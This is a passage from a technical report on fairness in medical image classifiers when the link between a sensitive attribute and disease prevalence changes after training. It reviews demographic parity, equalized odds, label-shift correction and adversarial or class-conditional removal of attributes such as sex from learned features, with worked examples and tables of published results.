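If at least one prevalence has changed, parity still holds only if the classifier is at chance in both groups, if it is at chance in one group and only that group's prevalence has changed, or if the two prevalences have changed in exactly the ratio that balances the equation. In the table, TPR − FPR is 0.60 in both groups, so parity survives only if both prevalences rise or fall by the same number of percentage points. At 55% and 25%, for example, the model would flag 43% of each group.

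A remark in the paper suggests that parity also holds if both prevalences change by the same factor, but the proof does not support this. Doubling both prevalences in the example gives unequal positive rates of 0.58 and 0.40.

The exceptions are unlikely to apply when the link between the sensitive attribute and the label disappears. If prevalence falls in one group and rises in the other, the two sides of the equation have opposite signs for any classifier that beats chance in both groups, so parity must fail.

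Equal PPVs also usually become unequal. Asiaee and Aryan describe the exceptions as a nonlinear constraint on the prevalences, which is simpler in terms of odds. A classifier that makes some false alarms can have equal PPVs in both training and use only if the ratio of the two groups' prevalence odds is the same in both. In the running example, this ratio is 6 in training and 1 in use.

### Unequal error rates outlast the link

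The proof that error rates stay constant also applies to unequal rates, so a gap between groups persists. In the running example, the model fitted by standard training with a 50% cut-off flags group 1 patients who have the pattern and nobody in group 0.

| | Training, group 1 | Training, group 0 | In use, group 1 | In use, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| FPR | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
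| Accuracy | 66% | 90% | 75% | 75% |

One could defend the difference in error rates at the training hospital, because the scores are calibrated there and group 0 patients with the pattern have only a 25% risk. This defence fails at the new clinic, where group 0 patients with the pattern have a 50% risk but the model still misses every sick patient in the group.

Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of fairness here, because it suggests that the problem has gone away. The accuracy gap between the groups shrinks from 24 percentage points to zero because patients with the pattern now have exactly a 50 percent chance of disease, so flagging them is right as often as it is wrong.

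These unequal error rates show up in a random test set from the training hospital, although the model's future miscalibration does not. A developer can therefore measure the gap in error rates before moving the model to the new clinic and expect the same gap there.

Pooled figures are harder to interpret. Group 1 makes up 80% of the sick in training and 50% in use, so the model's overall TPR falls from 24% to 15% although neither group's rate has changed. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, turn this into a definition of fairness. They hold the overall disease rate and the appearance of each kind of patient fixed, and let π be group 1's share of the sick. The overall TPR is then

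TPR₀ + π × (TPR₁ − TPR₀)

The overall TPR stays constant for every π exactly when the two groups have equal TPRs. A shift in the mix of sick patients can change the overall TPR by up to the gap between the two groups' TPRs.

Makar and D'Amour prove a similar result for the average error. They split it into four parts, one for each combination of diagnosis and group, and weight each part by its share of patients. When the link between group and diagnosis changes but overall prevalence does not, only the groups' shares within each diagnosis change. If a model's scores have the same distribution in both groups for each diagnosis, both groups have the same error within that diagnosis, so changing their shares leaves the average the same. This condition is equalized odds applied to the whole score, which is stricter than equalized odds at one cut-off.

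The usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy therefore depends on where one measures accuracy. In training, a model that uses the patient's group has the lower average error. But under Makar and D'Amour's assumptions, the best model among those whose error does not depend on the link between group and label also satisfies equalized odds.

Their chest X-ray experiment is consistent with this. The network from standard training had the highest AUROC when the test data had the same link as the training data, but its AUROC fell quickly as the link weakened or reversed. This AUROC was calculated for all patients together, so it can fall even when the ranking within each group is intact. Across the methods they compared, models that came closer to equalized odds had a steadier error over the six test sets, but this was not true of models that came closer to parity.

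### Conditions for other kinds of shift

Changes beyond the disease rate require a more general rule. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions in terms of the site S and the features V that a model uses as input. The notation Y ⊥ S | V means that for patients with the same V, the site provides no further information about Y.

| Measure | Carries over if | When only disease rates within groups change |
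|---|---|---|
| Error for a given input | Y ⊥ S \| V | Fails, since the same image now implies a different risk |
| Demographic parity | V ⊥ S \| A | Fails, since a group with more disease has more images that show it |
| Equalized odds | V ⊥ S \| Y, A | Holds |

The error condition keeps the error the same for each kind of patient, but the average error can still change if the new site sees a larger share of difficult cases. All three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Makar and D'Amour's result, for example, the average error stays the same under a change that violates the error condition for the full image.

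The parity condition implies that parity still holds if a clinic sees more patients from one group and each group is otherwise the same. But parity may not hold when the link between group and disease disappears, because that changes the makeup of the groups.

Singh and colleagues use the conditions to choose a model's inputs. In their example, a model predicts flu from virus exposure, age group and body temperature. Sites differ in age mix and in how well they measure temperature. A model without temperature satisfies both the error condition and the equalized-odds condition. In simulations, this model's accuracy stayed stable, but it became less fair unless the team also imposed equalized odds in training.

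They then tested the method on acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using data from about 24,000 intensive-care patients. They changed the share of women in the training data and deleted half of one blood test's results at the simulated new site. The model that excluded this test and used an equalized-odds constraint reduced the fairness violation by 47%, while the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking suited to rarer diseases, fell by 0.8%. Both shifts were artificial, and neither made the link between the sensitive attribute and the label disappear.

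The method cannot help with a vanishing link as this report defines it. If the site directly affects the disease rate within groups, no choice of inputs satisfies the error condition, and the algorithm returns no solution. The method is also harder to apply to images, because removing the pixels that reveal sex is harder than removing a blood test from a table.

### Restoring parity without new labels

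A hospital may have to maintain parity, for example to comply with the law. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method for this called TAP-GPPS. It adjusts a trained model to a new site using the site's images and the group each patient belongs to, but no diagnoses.

The first step is to estimate the new prevalence in each group. The share of patients that a model flags is a poor estimate by itself, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. But the TPR and FPR are known from the training hospital, so one can solve the formula for the positive rate:

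prevalence = (positive rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the parity example, the model would flag 25% of group 1 and 43% of group 0 at the new clinic. The estimated disease rates are (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.60 and (0.43 − 0.28) / 0.60, which both equal the true rate of 25%. Epidemiologists have long used this formula to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way.

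*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the idea to any number of diagnoses and proves that, with enough data, the estimate approaches the truth even if the model is biased or badly calibrated. With two outcomes, the model only has to flag the sick and the healthy at different rates. If the rates are close, the formula divides by a small number, so small errors in the counts become large errors in the estimate. Asiaee and Aryan apply the estimator to each group separately. They also test an alternative that corrects the scores using a guess at the prevalence, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats.

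Next, the method updates each patient's score to reflect the group's new prevalence. It multiplies the patient's odds of disease by the ratio of the group's new prevalence odds to its old ones.

Finally, it chooses a cut-off for each group so that the same share of both groups is positive. It tries a range of shares and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error. This estimate needs no new labels either, because the error in each group is

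π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR

and the method already has an estimate of every term.

Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on synthetic data with two groups. Prevalence rose from 30% in training to 50% in use for one group and fell from 50% to 30% for the other. The equalized-odds gap below is the difference in true positive rate between the groups plus the difference in false positive rate.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | PPV gap |
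|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| Cut-offs for parity, scores not corrected | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |

The method nearly removes the parity gap, but so does choosing new cut-offs without correcting the scores. New cut-offs are enough because a clinic can count how many patients it flags without knowing their diagnoses. The correction also preserves the order of patients within a group, so both methods flag the same people at any given positive rate. The first two steps matter for choosing the rate and estimating the error, but not for parity.

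Achieving parity in this test increased the equalized-odds gap about fivefold and also widened the PPV gap. Prevalence still differed between the groups after the shift, so Bargh and colleagues' result applies and some conflict between the fairness measures was inevitable. If the link had disappeared completely and the model had separated sick from healthy people equally well in both groups, equalizing positive rates would also have equalized error rates.

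In a separate synthetic experiment, the team varied the groups' prevalences widely and kept the classifier fixed. The equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03, while the parity gap ranged from almost zero, when the groups had equal prevalence, to more than 0.2.

They also resampled Adult, a census dataset of about 48,000 people, to change the shares of men and women with high incomes. In the case closest to a vanishing link, 20% of one sex and 25% of the other had high incomes. TAP-GPPS reduced the parity gap there from 0.149 to 0.004, while accuracy fell from 0.855 to 0.850. With rates of 15% and 40%, the gap fell from 0.189 to 0.013, but accuracy dropped further, from 0.846 to 0.821.

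By the formula for positive rates, a difference of 5 percentage points in prevalence can account for at most 0.05 of the 0.149 parity gap. The remaining 0.10 or so must come from error rates that already differed between men and women, and making the income rates nearly equal did not remove it.

On the synthetic data, the method needed about 500 unlabelled people per group to bring the parity gap below 0.05, a sample that a busy hospital could collect quickly. None of the study's four datasets contains images, so it is still unknown how well the method works on scans.

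### Do the images stay the same?

All the results for equalized odds, and the prevalence estimates in TAP-GPPS, depend on the assumption that images of a given diagnosis and group look the same in both places. Lipton and colleagues make the corresponding assumption without groups and call it strong but reasonable for diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. In a pneumonia outbreak, a larger share of people who cough have pneumonia, but the disease may look the same as before.

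Whether equalized odds still holds after prevalence changes depends on why it changed. An outbreak may not change how the disease looks. A screening programme also raises the number of recorded cases, but it finds many of them early, when the signs are fainter. The mix of sick patients then differs from the training data, and the model will probably miss more of them. If the programme reaches one group more than the other, equalized odds can fail.

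The prevalence estimate would also be wrong. Suppose 25% of group 1 is sick at the new clinic, but the disease is milder, so the model's TPR there is 0.50 instead of 0.70. The model flags 20% of the group, and the formula, still using 0.70, gives a prevalence of 17%. A clinic that saw only the positive rate could not distinguish this from a real fall in disease.

Singh and colleagues point out that the equalized-odds condition cannot be tested without labelled data from the new site. This assumption has failed in practice, for example on the skin images that Schrouff and colleagues compared between the United States and Colombia.

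## Removing the attribute from the model's internal features

Fair representation learning aims to train a model whose internal features do not reveal the patient's group, whereas new cut-offs change only the model's decisions. Zemel and colleagues introduced the idea in 2013 to achieve demographic parity. Other researchers have since used it to improve accuracy, either on data like the training data or after a distribution shift.

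A representation is marginally invariant if it has the same distribution in every group. Parikh and colleagues prove that marginal invariance implies demographic parity, since a prediction layer that receives the same mix of inputs from both groups must flag the same share of each. This is a disadvantage when the link between group and disease disappears after training, because parity at the training hospital then usually becomes a gap at the new clinic. Removing the attribute might still make the model more accurate there, and most of the research concerns that possibility.

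### Training against an attribute predictor

The best-known algorithm is adversarial training, often called DANN, for domain-adversarial neural network. Ganin and Lempitsky proposed it in 2015 to hide which dataset an image came from. Fairness researchers use it to hide a sensitive attribute instead. The network has a feature extractor (the backbone) and two predictors that both read its representation. One predicts the disease and the other predicts the attribute. Each round of training goes as follows:

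1. The feature extractor computes representations for a batch of images.
2. Both predictors make their guesses, and the program calculates the cross-entropy loss of each.
3. The disease predictor's weights shift to reduce the disease loss.
4. The attribute predictor's weights shift to reduce the attribute loss, so it gets better at finding whatever trace of the group remains.
5. The feature extractor's weights shift to reduce the disease loss and increase the attribute loss.

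Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, write the feature extractor's objective as a single loss:

L = L_disease − λ × L_attribute

The penalty weight λ controls how much accuracy in predicting disease can be traded for removing the attribute from the features. At λ = 0, the features are learned as in standard training.

In practice, a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the attribute predictor carries out step 5. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged. On the way back, it flips the sign of the gradient, which is the list of directions in which to shift each weight. The correction that would have made the attribute easier to predict from the representation now makes it harder. After training, the developer discards the attribute predictor, so the hospital does not need to record the attribute.

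A weak attribute predictor can fail even when the representation still contains information about the attribute, so researchers usually check the finished representation by training a new predictor on it.

### What the penalty weight does

In the running example, suppose the image clearly shows both the group and the disease pattern. The table compares three feature extractors, each with the best possible predictors on top. With two groups of equal size, an attribute predictor that gets no information about the group has a loss of 0.693.

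| What the representation contains | Disease loss | Attribute loss | Best of the three when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern and the group | 0.476 | 0 | Below 0.09 |
| The pattern only | 0.536 | 0.690 | Between 0.09 and 2.5 |
| The pattern, plus false marks on 60 patients in group 0 | 0.545 | 0.693 | Above 2.5 |

A developer who expects the link to vanish wants the representation that contains only the pattern. But this representation still reveals a little about the group, because 180 of 1,000 patients in group 1 have the pattern and only 120 of 1,000 in group 0. To hide the group completely, the feature extractor can mark another 60 patients in group 0 as if they had the pattern, but it has to detect their group to do this. Parikh and colleagues make the same point more generally, that strict invariance can require a model to treat similar patients from different groups differently.

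At the new clinic, about 58 of the 850 patients in group 0 without the pattern would still get false marks, while nobody in group 1 would. A real network has many more options than these three, so its features change more gradually as λ rises, but a larger penalty can still do harm after the group cues are gone.

Parikh and colleagues also restate a limit on accuracy. Suppose a model flags the same share r of both groups. In a group with prevalence π, it must be wrong for at least |r − π| of the patients, because the number it flags differs from the number who are sick by that much. Adding up the two groups' error rates e₀ and e₁ gives

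e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₁ − π₀|

In the running example, the sum is at least 0.30 no matter how clear the images are. This lower bound falls to zero once the link disappears and both groups have the same prevalence.

### Why removal needs a link that will disappear

Jones and colleagues generalize this argument in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning*. They use mutual information, I(A; R), which measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about A and is zero only when the two are independent. They define two properties a user of the method would want.

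Removal is effective if standard training would have encoded the attribute and the fair representation does not:

I(A; R_standard) > I(A; R_fair) = 0, in the training data

Removal is harmless if the fair representation contains as much information about the label as the whole image does:

I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X), in the data the model meets in use

As before, X_Z is the disease features and X_A is the attribute features. Data are unbiased if X_A provides no information about the label beyond what X_Z provides. The proof has four steps.

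- A representation that is independent of A can depend only on X_Z.
- Standard training produces a representation independent of A exactly when the training data are unbiased. So if removal is effective, the training data must be biased.
- The information in the image splits into two parts, I(Y; X) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z). A representation built from X_Z can contain at most the first term. So if removal is harmless, the second term must be zero, which means that the data in use are unbiased.
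- The same data cannot be both biased and unbiased. If removal is both effective and harmless, the training data and the data in use must therefore have different distributions.

In the running example, the pattern and the group together contain 0.086 units of information about the diagnosis at the training hospital, while the pattern alone contains 0.026. Removing the group there discards most of the information available to the model. At the new clinic, both figures are 0.026, so removing the group loses no information.

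Anyone who uses the method to improve accuracy is therefore assuming that the link will disappear. Splitting one dataset at random leaves the link in the test data, so a benchmark built this way cannot show the improvement. Jones and colleagues use the result to explain why several large benchmarks found no consistent gain over standard training.

Their first step, however, is too strong. The feature extractor that puts false marks on 60 patients produces a representation that is independent of A but still depends on the group cues in X_A. The second step would also fail if the disease features were perfect. The training data would then count as unbiased, even with prevalences of 40% and 10%, but the features would still reveal something about the group.

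The conclusion still holds despite both problems, because a shorter argument supports it. Suppose the two distributions are the same and removal is harmless. The correct risk score for each image can then be calculated from the fair representation, which is independent of A, so the score must be independent of A too. If standard training keeps only the information needed for that score, its representation is also independent of A, and there was nothing to remove.

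Both versions of the proof assume that standard training ignores irrelevant features, but in real networks it often doesn't. Parikh and colleagues trained models for edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on CheXpert after removing half of the sick women from the dataset. A new classifier could then predict sex from the models' representations with an AUROC of 0.98, far higher than the modest link between sex and disease would require.

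Jones and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when a network is underfitted or has too little data. Removing the attribute might then help even without a shift, by discouraging the network from learning irrelevant detail. They doubt that this benefit matters much for large networks trained on large datasets, but many medical datasets are small.

The proof also does not show how well removal works when the link does vanish. Making the features independent of A does not guarantee that the network has learned the true disease features. Proving that it has would require strong assumptions, so this part of the question has to be tested by experiment.

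### Who is harmed when the image hides the group

The potential gain from removal depends on how much harm the bias does under standard training. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) studied this harm for missed diagnoses in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained standard networks and tested them on the original labels. They did this for the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, whose separability ranges from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

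For example, among patients whose images carry a true risk of 60%, only 45% of those in the affected group have a positive label after the relabelling. If the network can detect the group, it gives these patients a score of 45% and misses them at a cut-off of 50%, while patients in the other group keep their score of 60%. If it cannot detect the group, and the groups are equally common among these images, it gives everyone 52.5%. The other group's correct labels therefore keep the affected group's scores above the cut-off.

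The results fit this account. Accuracy did not fall significantly for either group when separability was below 0.9. Above 0.9, it fell more and more for the mislabelled group and mostly held steady for the other. When separability is low, the loss of accuracy is spread over both groups, so comparing them may not reveal it.

The team also froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict the attribute. In networks trained on the mislabelled data, the new layer recovered more of the attribute when the images showed it more clearly. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant association between the two. This somewhat supports the assumption that standard training picks up an attribute mainly when the labels make it useful.

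### Eleven combinations and 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues then tested removing the attribute on the same eleven combinations, drawn from two chest X-ray datasets, two skin-image datasets and one set of retinal photographs. Depending on the attribute, group 1 was women, patients aged 60 or over, non-White patients or people with darker skin. For each combination, they trained models on the original data and on the three biased versions described earlier, in which half of group 1's sick patients had their images blurred, were missing or were labelled healthy. They tested all the models on unaltered data.

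They compared standard training with adversarial removal and with a variant that removes the attribute within each diagnosis. They ran each method five times on each version of the data, for a total of 11 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 660 runs. While tuning the penalty weight, they made sure that the attribute predictor did no better than always guessing the more common group, to ensure that the penalty affected the network.

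The published plots show the difference in accuracy between adversarial removal and standard training, in percentage points.

| Training data | Accuracy compared with standard training | Approximate scale of the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | The same or worse for both groups in all eleven combinations | −20 to 0 |
| Half of group 1's sick patients blurred | Better for group 1 where separability is high, worse where it is low | −10 to +2.5 |
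| Half of group 1's sick patients missing | Little benefit, and large losses where separability is low | −30 to 0 |
| Half of group 1's sick patients labelled healthy | Little benefit, and large losses where separability is low | −30 to 0 |

The gains were at most a few points, while the worst losses were many times larger. Removal helped little in the version with missing patients, which is the closest to a vanishing link because its training data has an added difference in disease rate between the groups that is absent from the test data.

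Separability predicted the benefit of removal well. Averaged over the three kinds of bias, the rank correlation between the two was 0.60 for group 0 and 0.56 for group 1, both statistically significant. A correlation of 0.60 means that in 44 of the 55 possible pairs of combinations, the one with higher separability benefited more from removal. Jones and colleagues suggest that when an attribute is hard to see, the features that predict it overlap more with the features of the disease, so removing the attribute's features damages those of the disease.

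Some of the apparent effect of separability may instead come from dataset size or image type. The six combinations with the highest separability are all chest X-rays from two very large datasets, while the one with the lowest comes from the tiny PAPILA dataset. Adversarial training is hard to stabilise on little data, and the team used the same penalty weight for all the datasets. A cleaner test would vary separability within one dataset, for example by adding faint or obvious markers of the group to the same images.

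The success with blurred images may also be partly due to how the team made them. Every blurred image came from a sick patient in group 1, so blur was a sure sign of both the disease and the group. A penalty on group information would make the network less likely to rely on blur, which would help on test data without blur. Late referral or a real difference in anatomy would rarely produce such a clear sign of both.

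The result for wrong labels is harder to explain. If the network could not tell the groups apart, the same averaging as before should give an obviously sick patient in group 1 a score of about 75% instead of 50%. That should help group 1, but adversarial training mostly didn't, so it probably has drawbacks that cancel the benefit.

### Stronger links and a comparison with rebalancing

Müller and Berens used a much stronger link. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on CheXpert images chosen so that about 95% of the men and 5% of the women had it. They then tested the networks on two sets, one with no link between sex and effusion and one with the link reversed. Only the first set represents a link that disappears after training, while the second is a stress test that exaggerates any reliance on sex.

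Besides adversarial removal, the study tested methods that split the representation into one part for the disease and one for sex. These methods penalise statistical dependence between the parts, measured by distance correlation or by mutual information, which is estimated with an extra network (MINE). For comparison, the study included simple rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations, here women with an effusion and men without one, until sex no longer predicts the disease.

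| Method | AUROC, no link | AUROC, link reversed | Accuracy of guessing sex from the disease features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial removal with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
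| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

Adversarial removal helped more on this dataset than in the 660 runs, probably mostly because the link was stronger, so performance under standard training could fall much further. But rebalancing helped about twice as much when the link vanished and took a fraction of the time. Adding adversarial removal to rebalancing made the results worse. The best of the other methods performed about the same as rebalancing, with differences of 0.01 that are well within the variation between training runs.

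The distance correlation penalty did almost nothing by itself but worked well after rebalancing. This makes sense because sex and effusion agree in 95% of the training images. A part of the features that predicts effusion accurately and a part that predicts sex accurately must then be strongly dependent, so the penalty works against accuracy until the data are rebalanced.

Adversarial training has the same problem if it removes sex completely. Under Parikh and colleagues' bound, the error rates for men and women would then add up to at least 0.90, so accuracy on the training data could not exceed 55%. The actual network removed sex only partly, and it could still be predicted to some extent from the internal features.

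A fourth penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, lowered the AUROC to 0.74 on the set with no link. Müller and Berens suggest that it may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem is that the penalty compares the distributions of the two parts, which can match perfectly even if one part is a copy of the other.

Sex could be predicted from the features about equally well after rebalancing (67%) and after adversarial removal (69%). But when the link was reversed, the AUROC was 0.84 after rebalancing and 0.64 after adversarial removal. Here too, how well an attribute can be predicted from the features is a poor guide to how much the disease predictor uses it.

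Kina and Petersen found something similar with chest drains and pneumothorax. On images where the usual link between the two did not hold, a standard network had an AUROC of 0.23. Recalibrating its scores raised this to 0.73 without changing the features, so the network had already learned signs of the disease.

The ranking was different on retinal scans. Müller and Berens added an artificial noise pattern to the scans and linked it to drusen, deposits under the retina. When the link was reversed, adversarial removal had an AUROC of 0.93, rebalancing 0.90, and standard training 0.74. The results varied a lot between runs, by about 0.05 for adversarial removal and 0.09 for rebalancing. Distance correlation with rebalancing reached 0.98, so combining the two approaches can be worthwhile. However, an artificial noise pattern is probably easier to separate from a disease than a patient's sex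 is.

### Several attributes at once

Medical data usually contain links between the label and more than one attribute. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the mutual-information approach to several attributes. Its network has one part for the diagnosis and one for each attribute, and the penalty applies to the information shared between the diagnosis part and all the others together. The method also adjusts each task's weight during training so that easy tasks, such as recognising sex, do not dominate.

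Two experiments used pleural effusion in CheXpert. The first linked the disease to both sex and age, with 90% of each diagnosis coming from a chosen class. The second linked it only to sex and left age and other lung diseases as they naturally occurred. In a third, networks classified people as younger or older from brain scans, with age linked to sex and to the study the scan came from. The figures are accuracies in percent.

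| Experiment | Test data | Standard training | Rebalancing | MIMM-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, sex and age linked | Same links | 82.6 | 77.7 | 86.3 |
| | No links | 64.0 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| | Links reversed | 42.6 | 70.3 | 70.4 |
| X-rays, only sex linked | Same link | 85.4 | 74.2 | 81.7 |
| | No link | 71.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| | Link reversed | 57.4 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Brain scans | Same links | 96.3 | 91.8 | 84.2 |
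| | No links | 70.2 | 87.3 | 82.6 |
| | Links reversed | 27.2 | 81.9 | 82.8 |

Fay and colleagues emphasise the reversed test sets, where MIMM-X always has the highest accuracy. In the experiment with sex and age, it leads rebalancing by 0.1 percentage points, or about three of the 2,692 X-rays. On the test sets with no links, the two methods tie in that experiment, and rebalancing is clearly better on the brain scans. MIMM-X lost very little accuracy on the brain scans between the original and reversed links, but partly because it started lower. A model with equally mediocre accuracy on every test set would also show little or no drop.

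When only sex was linked to the disease, standard training did almost as well as the other methods once the link was gone. MIMM-X beat standard training by 1.4 points, or about 31 of 2,204 images. The difference was much larger when the link was reversed, so a study that reports only reversed links can make the problem look more serious than it would be at a hospital where the link has disappeared.

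When the original links held, MIMM-X was more accurate than rebalancing in both X-ray experiments, and in one of them it also beat standard training. The proof by Jones and colleagues does not rule this out, since it assumes unlimited data and this network had only 4,126 training images. The lead over standard training was also small, at about 15 of 408 validation images.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Its accuracy on the brain scans without links was 53.5% before the team added the two mechanisms that adjust the weights, and 82.6% with both. Fay and colleagues criticize rebalancing for more than tripling the size of the training set. In Müller and Berens's comparison, however, rebalanced training finished much sooner than MINE because it needed fewer passes through the data. Both approaches require the developer to know the attributes in advance.

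### Does injected bias resemble real bias?

The studies create links of very different strengths. One way to compare them is to divide the odds of disease in one group by the odds in the other, which gives a ratio that does not depend on how common the disease is overall.

| Training data | Ratio of the groups' odds of disease |
|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, half of group 1's sick patients missing | 2, on top of any existing difference |
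| Running example, 40% and 10% | 6 |
| Fay and colleagues, 90% agreement | about 81 |
| Makar and D'Amour, 90% agreement | 81 |
| Müller and Berens, 95% agreement | 361 |

A ratio of 361 between men and women would be extraordinary for pleural effusion. Müller and Berens defend their choice by citing a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays, in which almost all the positive images came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. Networks learned to recognise the source by its text markers and image borders. This argument is good when the attribute is the hospital or the scanner, but less convincing for sex, age or race, where such extreme differences are rare outside diseases like breast cancer.

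They also varied the strength of the link. At 70% agreement the ratio is about 5, close to the running example. On CheXpert, several methods, including rebalancing, adversarial removal and MINE, improved on standard training between 70% and 85% agreement. With the artificial noise on retinal scans, the benefit appeared only at around 90%. Adversarial removal without rebalancing got worse on CheXpert above 90%, where it is most needed. The test data in all these comparisons had a strongly reversed link, so the benefit for a link that merely vanishes was probably smaller.

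Another weakness is that any bias in the original datasets used by Jones and colleagues, such as missed diagnoses, is also present in the test data. A standard network gains accuracy on these data by reproducing the bias, while a network without group information loses accuracy, which makes removal look somewhat worse than it is. The team expects the existing bias to be smaller than the bias it added. This is plausible because the added bias affected half of a group's diagnoses, but it is hard to check without re-examining patients.

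Injected bias is also simpler than real bias. The researchers choose at random which patients' images to blur, drop or relabel, whereas a hospital is more likely to miss mild cases or patients with other illnesses. These errors change what a typical sick patient in the group looks like, so the disease rate, the images and the labels can all be biased together. The second X-ray experiment by Fay and colleagues is a step towards such data because it kept the natural distributions of age and other lung diseases, but the researchers had still created the link that disappeared in the test.

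## Removing the attribute separately within each diagnosis

When a disease is more common in one group, its signs also help predict the group, so marginal invariance forces the network to erase some information about the disease. This happens even with a sign that every sick patient has and no healthy patient has.

The total damage is fixed, but the network can distribute it in different ways. The table shows three ways to flag the same share of both groups at the training hospital in the running example, with 1,000 patients in each group.

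| Share flagged in each group | Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 0 | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 300 false alarms | 0.30 |
| 25% | 150 missed cases | 150 false alarms | 0.30 |
| 10% | 300 missed cases | None | 0.30 |

All three sums equal the lower bound from the previous section, which Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* for any classifier with demographic parity. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 15% or more. The bound counts both groups equally, whatever their size. If group 0 were a small minority, a hospital could flag 40% of everyone and report a low overall error rate while giving 30% of group 0 a wrong result.

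A network that has learned to make these errors keeps making them after the link disappears. For example, the network that flags 25% of each group misses 37.5% of the sick patients in group 1 and flags one in six of the healthy patients in group 0. At the new clinic, where each group has 250 sick and 750 healthy patients, that means about 94 missed cases in group 1 and 125 false alarms in group 0. A network that used only the perfect sign would make no errors at either site.

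### Comparing patients with the same diagnosis

Class-conditional invariance is a weaker requirement. The representation must have the same distribution in both groups among sick patients, and again among healthy patients:

P(representation | Y = y, A = 0) = P(representation | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

The perfect sign passes this test, and so does the weaker pattern in the running example, which is equally common in both groups among patients with the same diagnosis. Both signs still reveal something about a patient's group, but only because disease rates differ between the groups, so class-conditional invariance allows them. It rules out features such as body shape, which reveal a patient's sex even among patients with the same diagnosis.

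Equalized odds follows directly. The prediction layer sees only the representation, so if sick patients in the two groups supply it with the same mix of inputs, it flags the same share of them. The same reasoning applies to healthy patients. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, proved this for any classifier built on such a representation. They also showed that the lower bound on the errors no longer applies. Its general form is

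e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₁ − π₀| − (difference in positive rates)

where e₀ and e₁ are the groups' error rates and π₀ and π₁ their prevalences. A perfect classifier flags 40% of one group and 10% of the other, so the right-hand side is zero. This makes low error rates possible but doesn't guarantee them. A model that flags everyone with the weaker pattern is still wrong for 34% of group 1 and 16% of group 0 in training.

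To train such a network, Zhao and colleagues modify the adversarial method. They use two attribute predictors, one for sick patients and one for healthy patients, and the feature extractor is trained to make both fail. In the running example, 80% of the sick belong to group 1, so always guessing group 1 would be right for 80% of them. The loss therefore adds up each predictor's error rates in the two attribute groups. Any constant guess then scores 1, and a predictor can score below 1 only by using information about the group that remains in the features.

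Other methods measure the distance between the groups directly, without an attribute predictor. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference in a function's average between two sets of representations, taken over a large family of functions. With a suitable family, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The class-conditional penalty is the MMD between the groups among the sick plus the MMD between them among the healthy.

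### Why one kind of invariance survives the shift

Suppose the network stays fixed, and images from patients with a given group and diagnosis look the same at the new clinic. In each group, the representation is then a mixture of two distributions:

P(representation | A = a) = π_a × P(representation | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − π_a) × P(representation | Y = 0, A = a)

Parikh and colleagues use this equation to compare the two kinds of invariance. A change in prevalence changes only the weights π_a and 1 − π_a. Class-conditional invariance is a property of the two distributions being mixed, so it still holds when the weights change. Asiaee and Aryan apply the same argument to a classifier's error rates.

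Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group when all diagnoses are combined. If the groups have different disease rates, this is possible only if the representation carries no information about the disease or the network treats patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on their group. That different treatment offsets the gap in disease rates at the training hospital, but usually not at hospitals with other rates.

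If the link disappears completely, the weights become equal in the two groups, so a class-conditionally invariant representation becomes marginally invariant too, without retraining.

### Tests on tables and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance in 1,800 training runs on five tabular datasets and 60 on chest X-rays. The tabular datasets cover income, occupation, violent crime, credit default and reoffending. The X-ray tasks were to detect edema and cardiomegaly in CheXpert images, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

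Adversarial training failed to remove sex from the X-ray representations. A new classifier could still predict sex from them with an AUROC of about 0.95, whether the network had trained against one attribute predictor or used the class-conditional version. The main comparison therefore used fair normalizing flows, a method that fits an explicit probability distribution to each group and trains the representation to bring the distributions together.

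The table gives results for the strongest penalty after the team removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate.
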